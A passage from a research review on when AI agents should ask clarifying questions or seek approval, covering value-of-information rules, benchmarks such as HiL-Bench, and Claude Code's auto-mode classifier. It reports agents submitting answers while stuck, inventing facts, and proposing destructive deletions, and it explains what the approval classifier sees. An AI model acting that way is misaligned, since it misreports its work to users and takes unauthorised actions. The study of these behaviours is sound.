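It also did best on flights. In shopping, it tied with the best alternative at the lower cost and fell slightly behind at the higher one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks, its largest lead was 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05 per question. At 0.10, it scored 1.38, while a 50% confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. If the model's beliefs were accurate, the rule should do no worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers.

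### Fixed confidence thresholds

A much simpler rule is to have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, say 90%. This works well if all mistakes are about equally serious and someone has tuned the threshold for the task. As the branch example shows, the right threshold depends on the stakes. Similarly, Tang and colleagues note in their survey of proactive agents that a fixed threshold on the probability that a user needs help is not generally optimal unless the other features of the action stay the same.

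A pair of dialogues in Dong and colleagues' work, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, shows that a confidence threshold can make an agent ask too many questions or too few. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55% confidence. The threshold agent needed 17 questions to reach 90% and made the same guess. In the diagnosis, the threshold agent reached 90% after nine questions and wrongly settled on irritable bowel syndrome, while the other agent asked four more questions and changed its answer to constipation. The examples are hand-picked, but they fit the averages in the table, where the threshold agent asked too few questions about illnesses.

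Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because their two agents form beliefs in the same way and differ in the stopping rule. The agents answered ambiguous trivia questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which exists in several versions. One agent used the value of information to decide when to stop asking clarifying questions, and the other stopped when its uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold. With a small Llama model, the first asked 1.9 clarifying questions on average and scored 0.537 out of 1 for correctness, while the second asked 3.9 and scored 0.522.

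The gap grew when simulated users could correct a wrong answer. With a larger allowance for questions, the value-of-information agent went from 5.2 questions to 2.4, plus 1.2 corrections, because it could rely on users to correct its mistakes. The threshold agent went from 3.9 questions to 9.9. It could not account for the possibility that a correction might be less burdensome than another question.

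The gains in correctness were modest, though. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an agent that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. An ordinary prompted agent scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, slightly above the value-of-information agent's 0.537. The researchers' method had a larger benefit in simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%.

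Sometimes the agent can avoid asking by choosing an action that suits several intents. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered the trivia questions by listing every version of the film with its actor, and these direct answers scored higher than all the methods that asked for clarification. The scoring did not penalise length, and a user may not want four answers to one question. But where such an action is acceptable, it raises the value of acting now and so lowers the value of asking. The agent has no such option with the two branches, since deleting both would be worse than guessing.

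### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Both the threshold and the value-of-information rule depend on the model's probabilities, which are often wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) addressed this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known error rate. Its system, KnowNo, was for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

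Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which of the five lettered options is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score.

The system needs examples to interpret those scores. The researchers collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the right option, and for each one computed 1 minus the score the model gave that option. A high number means the model had little confidence in the right answer. To be right at least 85% of the time, the basic method sorts these numbers from low to high and takes the 341st, *q*, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least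 1 − *q*. It acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if more than one does.

If *q* is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps options with a score of 0.2 or more. Scores of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one would lead to a question, while 0.90 and 0.05 would not. (These scores are illustrative.)

The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples. Its number is then equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the order, so it has at least an 85% chance of falling within the first 341. Whenever it does, the right option is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time by asking in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

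For tasks with several steps, KnowNo treated each run as one example and used the model's lowest score for a correct step in that run. Checking each step separately would not have worked, because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later. On a real robot arm sorting toy food, KnowNo produced a correct plan in 76% of runs, against a target of 75%. It needed help in 92% of runs and at 58% of steps.

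The guarantee thus limits how often the robot gets the plan wrong, but not how many questions it asks. It is also an average over scenarios, so the robot could handle every easy request correctly, fail on most of the difficult ones, and still meet it. All errors count equally, so a 15% error rate might consist of bowls placed crookedly or of metal bowls put in the microwave. A designer who cares about the difference has to judge the stakes and set a stricter target for dangerous tasks.

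In practice, the guarantee is most likely to fail when the setting changes, because 400 examples from one kitchen are weak evidence about a workshop. Recalibrating is feasible but takes time, since the researchers needed 1.5 to 4 hours to label a set of examples. The guarantee also requires that the person answer correctly, that the text given to the model describe all the relevant objects, and that the robot be able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the plan.

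### Where the value calculation goes wrong

A value-of-information agent has no such guarantee, so overconfidence can badly hurt its results, especially when the stakes are high. In the case where a mistake has a payoff of −200, an agent that reports 99.5% confidence will delete the branch because it calculates an expected payoff of 8.95, compared with 8 for asking. If agents reporting that confidence are right 95% of the time, the true average payoff of deleting is −0.5.

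Overconfidence of this kind is common. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate under all three methods it tested. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking cases by certainty, but they needed recalibrating before they could be used as probabilities. Waiting until the work is finished does not solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that had seen a finished solution judged its chances less accurately than agents that estimated before starting. Training can help somewhat. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent rewarded for confidence that matched the eventual outcome became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but it did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would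 fail.

The agent must also predict how its own belief would change, and the proof that answers have non-negative value assumes that it updates correctly. If a model is 90% sure and expects to be 97% sure whichever way the user answers, its beliefs are incoherent, because an answer can't be guaranteed in advance to support the same conclusion. With a penalty of 5 for a mistake, the calculation would still give this useless question a value of 1.05. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this sort of fault by checking whether a model's changes of mind are predictable from its earlier beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updating got worse as interactions in strategic games went on, which is a concern for agents that ask many questions.

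Looking only one question ahead causes a different error, because the agent can skip questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose deleting a branch is safe only if its work has been merged and nobody is using it, and each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. A safe deletion gains 10 points, an unsafe one loses 200, and each question loses 1. Neither question is worth asking alone, because after a "yes" the agent would still be only 50% sure and would leave the branch alone. Asking the second question only if the first answer is "yes" gains 2.5 points on average and loses 1.5 to the questions, but an agent that looks one question ahead would ask neither. Both value-of-information methods above have this limitation, and it may partly explain why Dong and colleagues' agent stopped too soon on the animals. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, and the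 value of an answer also changes as the work proceeds.

The agent also needs utilities. Dong and colleagues assigned 1 to an animal and 10 to a diagnosis, and applied the same penalty to every question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set how many words they were willing to read and write, and penalized only messages that exceeded that limit. In practice, the burden of a question varies with the person's day and with how many other agents need their attention. An agent can still respond to a rough description of that burden. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one version that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was an executive. The agent reached 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints with the first user and 56% with the executive, but each question to the executive brought a larger gain.

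Precise utilities often don't matter. In the branch example, the designer only needs to know whether the harm from a mistake is greater or less than 10, which is clear for most mistakes. For the worst outcomes, it may be better not to assign a utility at all. The survey by Tang and colleagues excludes any action whose chance of severe loss is above a fixed limit, however large its expected benefit, before comparing the remaining options.

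Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, and a language model playing a user is usually more helpful than a person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human judges, who agreed with it on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. When the simulated user had rejected an answer, the judges agreed in only 8 of 18 cases. The team also tested simulated users who responded to 20% of questions with unhelpful replies like "Just go with your best guess", and their method kept its advantage. People can be unhelpful in other ways, as shown in a November 2026 benchmark with human participants.

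### What a missing fact is worth

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds that benchmark, Ask2Decide, from planning problems that a program called a solver can solve exactly. The solver can compute how much each missing fact matters, so nobody has to estimate whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark's 43 tasks include routing vehicles, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates. In each task, the agent gets a short request and incomplete records, and an "operator", either a person or a simulation, has the missing facts.

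For each fact, the solver considers two versions of the problem, one in which the fact holds and one in which it doesn't. It scores a plan's loss from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out or is at least twice as costly as the best. The worth of the fact, which the researchers call its regret, is

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of the larger of the plan's two losses

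If one plan is best in both versions, the regret is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. Unlike the value of information, regret is based on the worse of the two cases, not an average, so the agent can calculate it without probabilities.

A fact can sound important and still have no regret. For example, a sweet factory can make at most $2,800 in profit today. If its records had an outdated price for glucose syrup, the best profit would appear to be $3,250, but the best recipe would be the same, so learning the true price would not change the factory's decision. The price of maltose does change the recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

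Regret also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, a rule limiting each ride to 25 minutes has zero regret if the agent knows only the records, but 0.141 once it knows the other missing facts. An agent that looks one question ahead would therefore see no reason to ask about the rule at the start. In the same task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but makes no difference. The study includes 95 of these harmless lookalikes, called twins, to test whether agents can tell the difference.

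The test covered GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks. When they received all the facts at the start, the range was 5% to 28%, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than an inability to plan.

The models were poor at choosing what to ask. Before submitting a first plan, the three that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. The preference for relevant facts disappeared on 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these, more than on the smaller ones, and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked at all.

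Feedback on a rejected plan hides much of this. After up to two revisions, the average loss fell from 0.60–0.98 to 0.42–0.62, and even GLM-5.3 Flash improved a good deal. The agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong without having to ask a good question. Relying on rejections is acceptable for a draft timetable, but the correction comes too late if drivers have already been sent out under the first plan.

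The sessions with people also showed how much simulated users can inflate an agent's measured performance. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, and participants often said only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7% of replies. The main results therefore use a second simulated operator, based on the human sessions, that left out the fact 48% of the time.

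The test is harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher might mention the driver who has to be back by ten. But this rule does not easily explain why the models showed no preference for relevant facts on the larger tasks, since they were free to name vehicle 1 instead of vehicle 2. Another limitation is that each model attempted each task only once. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank possible questions, though they have not yet tested this. An agent that already has a solver could try changing each vehicle's return time, see which changes alter the best plan, and ask about those return times first.

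## Timing questions in a long task

An agent on a long task can ask a question now or ten or fifty actions later. If it waits, it may have a better idea of what to ask, but it will also have done more work based on its guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second action would have saved nearly all of that work.

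They call this build-up commitment, and propose that it limits what a later answer can be worth:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(*t*) is the value of information at point *t* in the task, VOI(0) is the value of the same answer at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the commitment so far, from 0 to 1. If an answer was worth 10 points at the start and commitment has reached 0.3, the answer is now worth at most 7. It may be worth less because the agent also has to reconcile it with the work it has already done.

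Gulati and colleagues define *C* as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact. By that definition, *C* would be 1 if the very first action depended on the fact, so the formula makes more sense if *C* is a share of the whole task. The formula also assumes that the agent can't undo anything. That is true of a sent email, but an agent can rewrite a function, though it has to do the work again.

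An agent should commit to its assumptions about different facts at different speeds. A wrong idea of the goal affects almost every later action, but a missing input, such as which file holds the data, affects only the steps that use it. The agent can also often find the file by searching for it.

### Supplying the answer at different points

To test this, the team used 84 tasks from LHAW, a collection of tasks with details deliberately removed. They included short jobs with software tools (from the MCP-Atlas benchmark), office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany), and code repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three types, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted the tool jobs.

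The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with the information in the original request and without ever providing it. With three attempts per condition, this came to 6,048 runs. The table gives the share of task-and-model pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

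| Missing fact and type of task | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool jobs | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool jobs | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, office work | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, office work | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
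| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool jobs, an answer about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through as at the start. By 30%, three quarters of the benefit had gone, and by 70%, all of it. These jobs take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% is roughly the first or second action. In one job, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned early that this meant CSV, a plain table format, produced it straight away. By the halfway point, two of the three models had started on a different format and had to throw away three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

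The paper's abstract makes stronger claims than its tables support. According to the abstract, the success rate for goals returns to the no-answer level after 10% of the run, but in the tables it was still 0.50 at 30%, against 0.40 with no answer. The abstract also claims that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway. This overstates the result for the tool jobs, where an answer at 30% or 50% raised success by only 0.03, or about one more success among 28 pairs. The claim fits code repair better, where an input supplied halfway still raised success from 0.63 to 0.79.

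According to the abstract, any answer after the midpoint also leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Late answers about inputs did seem to hurt in the tool jobs, but in code repair every kind of answer still helped at the 70% and 90% points, by between 0.12 and 0.35. One likely reason is that an agent can keep editing its code until the tests run. Another is an artefact of the method, because some repairs normally needed only one action, so their five messages all arrived at the same moment, which flattens the curve.

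Many of the differences are small enough to be chance. For goals in the tool jobs, the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of 14 versus 9 successes among 18 pairs. In the office work, even agents that knew everything rarely succeeded, which left little room for timing to matter. After correction for the number of comparisons, the benefit was significant only for goals and constraints whose absence makes the task fail, and only up to 30% of the run.

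Wasted work shows a steadier pattern. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero at 10% to 21.7% at 90%. In code repair, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. The office agents wasted nothing at first because they had to open a browser and find the right page whatever the goal was. These figures probably overstate the waste, since an agent that searches a database for the right table learns something from the search.

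### When models choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office work in which agents could ask a simulated user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, once per session and on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though all three models had instructions warning that information might be missing and telling them to ask for it.

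Asking more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which definition of the first quarter to use, while Claude's questions were broader. Yet GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude completed 11%. Other differences between the models could explain this gap.

The models asked late, with 72% of first questions coming between 25% and 50% of the way through, but the sessions don't show that this did much harm. The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time. However, their "best time" to ask about goals comes from the short tool jobs, and in the office work the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference.

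### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent often can't ask all its questions before committing to an approach, because it can't see what is missing until it has begun. HiL-Bench, a test from the data company Scale AI, consists of tasks with this problem. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 software tasks and 150 database questions, which the agent answers by writing an SQL query. Annotators then planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in all.

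A blocker is a gap that stops the agent from finishing correctly. Of the blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one question asks about "quick" pit stops without defining the word. Each blocker had to be realistic, have one definite answer, and be impossible to guess or look up. A standard setting such as three retries didn't qualify, because an experienced programmer might guess it. The team kept a task only if models almost never passed it without help and at least one model usually passed it when given all the facts.

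In a test of whether the blockers emerge during the work, Claude Opus 4.6 received the database questions without access to the database. It asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will miss most of these blockers. But reading a database commits the agent to very little, so it can explore first and still ask before it builds anything.

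The benchmark scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and its Ask-F1 is 67%. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. Ask-F1 doesn't depend on timing, so a question asked just before the agent submits its work counts as much as one asked before it writes the first line.

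When given all the facts, the models passed 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they passed 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The table splits the results by type of task.

| Model | Database: all facts | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: all facts | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
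| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The fall is so steep partly because an agent needs the answer to every blocker in a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of spotting each of four blockers would find all four only 13% of the time. The simulated colleague is also strict, replying "irrelevant question" to anything too broad and resolving at most one blocker per question. A real colleague might volunteer the other answers.

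The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. According to *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research, Claude did this in 9 of 20 "alignment failures" (45%) when it had nobody to ask, and in 8 of 20 when it could ask. An alignment failure is a case where an agent pursues the wrong objective or makes something up.

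### Getting agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received the fraction of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one therefore adds 0.55 in total, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. The reward thus encourages questions that will probably not find a blocker, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task or how early it asks.

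The training worked anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the model also passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task improved its questions on the other, though by less. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, the size of the gains is uncertain, but the transfer suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps.

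Instructions can also make a large difference. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in May on commercial coding products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of them and Claude Code 3%. With tuned instructions and an additional tool for asking questions, they passed 53% and 15%. Codex responded best to being told that it must ask or fail. Claude Code improved more when the instructions no longer let it fill a gap by inferring the answer from existing code. Some products discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code, which made it hard or impossible to ask about gaps that appeared only during the work.

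Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the same list, about half the leader's score. These scores appear to be the share of tasks passed. They are not directly comparable with the April results, because Opus 4.6 scored 24% then.

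Agents still find it harder to work from incomplete instructions than to code from complete ones. Scale Labs reports that the best agents score about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark that HiL-Bench's software tasks are based on. The setting also matters a great deal. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions in Ask2Decide's planning problems, but it passes 56.3% of HiL-Bench, where the agent is told in its instructions that a knowledgeable colleague is available.

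### Who stops the work in practice

Benchmarks can show when an agent should have asked a question, but not how people and agents share that decision in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code with data from late 2025 and early 2026. Half of all turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next) lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for an agent to become committed to an approach. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

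Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its questions also became more common as the work got harder, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
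|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
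| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In the largest group of interruptions, users supplied something the agent lacked or corrected something it had got wrong. A well-timed question might have prevented some of these, although the agent could have avoided others by reading the code more carefully. The shares don't show how far into the work each interruption came, so we can't tell from them whether Claude Code asked early enough.

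People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in later means more work has already been built on the mistake, so this habit suits software, where most changes are easy to test and reverse.

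Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the product may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The default at the time was to ask for approval of each action, so some of the change may just be users turning that setting off. Anthropic has since changed the default. The study also covers only one company's product, and Claude did the sorting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

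### When the user changes the request

Sometimes the agent has nothing to ask about beforehand because the user changes their mind during the task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 165 website tasks, such as shopping and finding routes on a map. Partway through, the user sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, and the agent had to continue from that point.

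In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and recalculated both routes before answering. An agent that receives a new fact has to find everything it did based on the old one, including what it entered earlier in web forms.

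Most successful recoveries came within about ten actions of the message, but a later message did not always lead to worse results. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47.3% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57.0% when it came 80% of the way through. With the same delay, Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 47.3% to 42.4%, a difference of eight tasks. Waiting may have done so little harm because an agent can often go back and fill in a website's form again, and what it has learned about the site is still useful.

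Zou and colleagues also conclude that late messages hurt the performance of smaller models more. That finding needs checking, because the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error.

In a further test, Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5.5% with no messages to 41.8% with three. Each message contained a fact that the task required, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions are harmless. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate went from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three, even though it needed the information in the third.

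### When an interruption costs people least

The best moment for the agent to ask a question may be a bad one for the user. As Gulati and colleagues note, Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that the effect of an interruption depends on when it arrives. People generally cope best with an interruption between two parts of their own work, when they have less to keep in mind. Gulati and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, which found that interrupted people made up the time by working faster but felt more stressed, so a measure of how much they finished would miss the stress.

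The timing experiments above don't account for how disruptive a question is to someone who is busy. Gulati and colleagues' simulated users were never busy, and HiL-Bench applies the same penalty for an irrelevant question whether the person is idle or in the middle of a sentence.

An agent could use the commitment formula to weigh waiting against interrupting. Suppose an answer about the quarterly report is worth 10 points now, and each action that depends on it adds 5 percentage points to commitment. If the user will finish a paragraph while the agent takes four such actions, waiting lowers the most the answer can be worth from 10 to 8. The agent should wait only if the disruption to the user would outweigh those 2 points. But if the agent can meanwhile fetch daily sales figures, which it will need for either kind of quarter, commitment doesn't grow and it can hold the question until the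 user is free.

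## Human approval of risky actions

An agent can understand an instruction perfectly and still need permission to carry it out. An approval prompt helps only if the reader notices when something is wrong. Hardly anyone can carefully read hundreds of commands a day, so designers try to let harmless actions run, leave most of the rest to an automated check, and ask a person to review only the few that need human review.

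### Sorting actions by risk

Whether an action needs human approval depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects anything outside the user's own workspace, and whether the user authorised it. Actions that reach outside the workspace can cause colleagues to lose work because of a request they never saw. Deleting a branch is routine if the user named it, but alarming if the agent guessed which one to delete.

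For the request to "clean up old branches", a sensible routing might look like this:

| Proposed action | Can anyone undo it? | Who could lose work? | Did the user authorise it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's notes on branches | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Yes | Run it |
| Delete a local branch whose work exists elsewhere | Easily | The user | Yes, by any reading | Run it and report |
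| Delete three remote branches that the user named | With difficulty | Colleagues | Yes, explicitly | Automated check |
| Delete every remote branch that matches a pattern | With difficulty | Colleagues | Unclear | Ask the user |

People who use coding agents sort requests in much the same way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear limits. By contrast, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less willing when a request didn't fit the task. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the C drive, prefers to ask why and then do any deleting personally.

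### One request in Claude Code

Claude Code's version of this routing is called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

When handling the request about old branches, the agent can search the project's files for a clean-up rule and save a list of candidate branches in the project folder, both without a check. Its git commands are shell commands, so they go to the classifier, the model used in place of a human approver. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

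The classifier starts with a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no output and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model processes the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

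The classifier should allow a command that only lists the remote branches. It should block one that deletes every remote branch matching a pattern, because it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It is also instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and can delete the merged local branches instead, or ask about the remote ones. Returning to manual approval after three refusals in a row makes sense because the agent probably can't finish without authority it doesn't have. The limit of 20 refusals in a session also covers an agent whose refused actions are scattered among harmless ones. The classifier is designed to always refuse a few kinds of action, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto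 mode or run the command by hand.

### How carefully people read prompts

Users approve 97% of single commands in Claude Code, so each answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if they were harmless. Testing for carelessness requires showing people actions known to be dangerous and seeing how they respond.

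Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

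Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering repeated prompts, would explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why people missed 83% of the commands near the start. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. Some testers may also not have recognised the danger, or not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

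The last possibility is a good reason not to apply the 13.6% to programmers working on their own code, who have more to lose. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which usually makes people more careful. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the decline. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the comparison. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands.

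Independent researchers have found the same habits, mostly through self-reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to describe themselves favorably. In a study of 16 users of AI agents for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they click "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Poor user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let actions run without prompts. People are more likely to report incidents than uneventful use, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often switching off prompts leads to harm.

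Many users turn off permission prompts, however. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off. Without an automated check, these users would realistically have no check at all.

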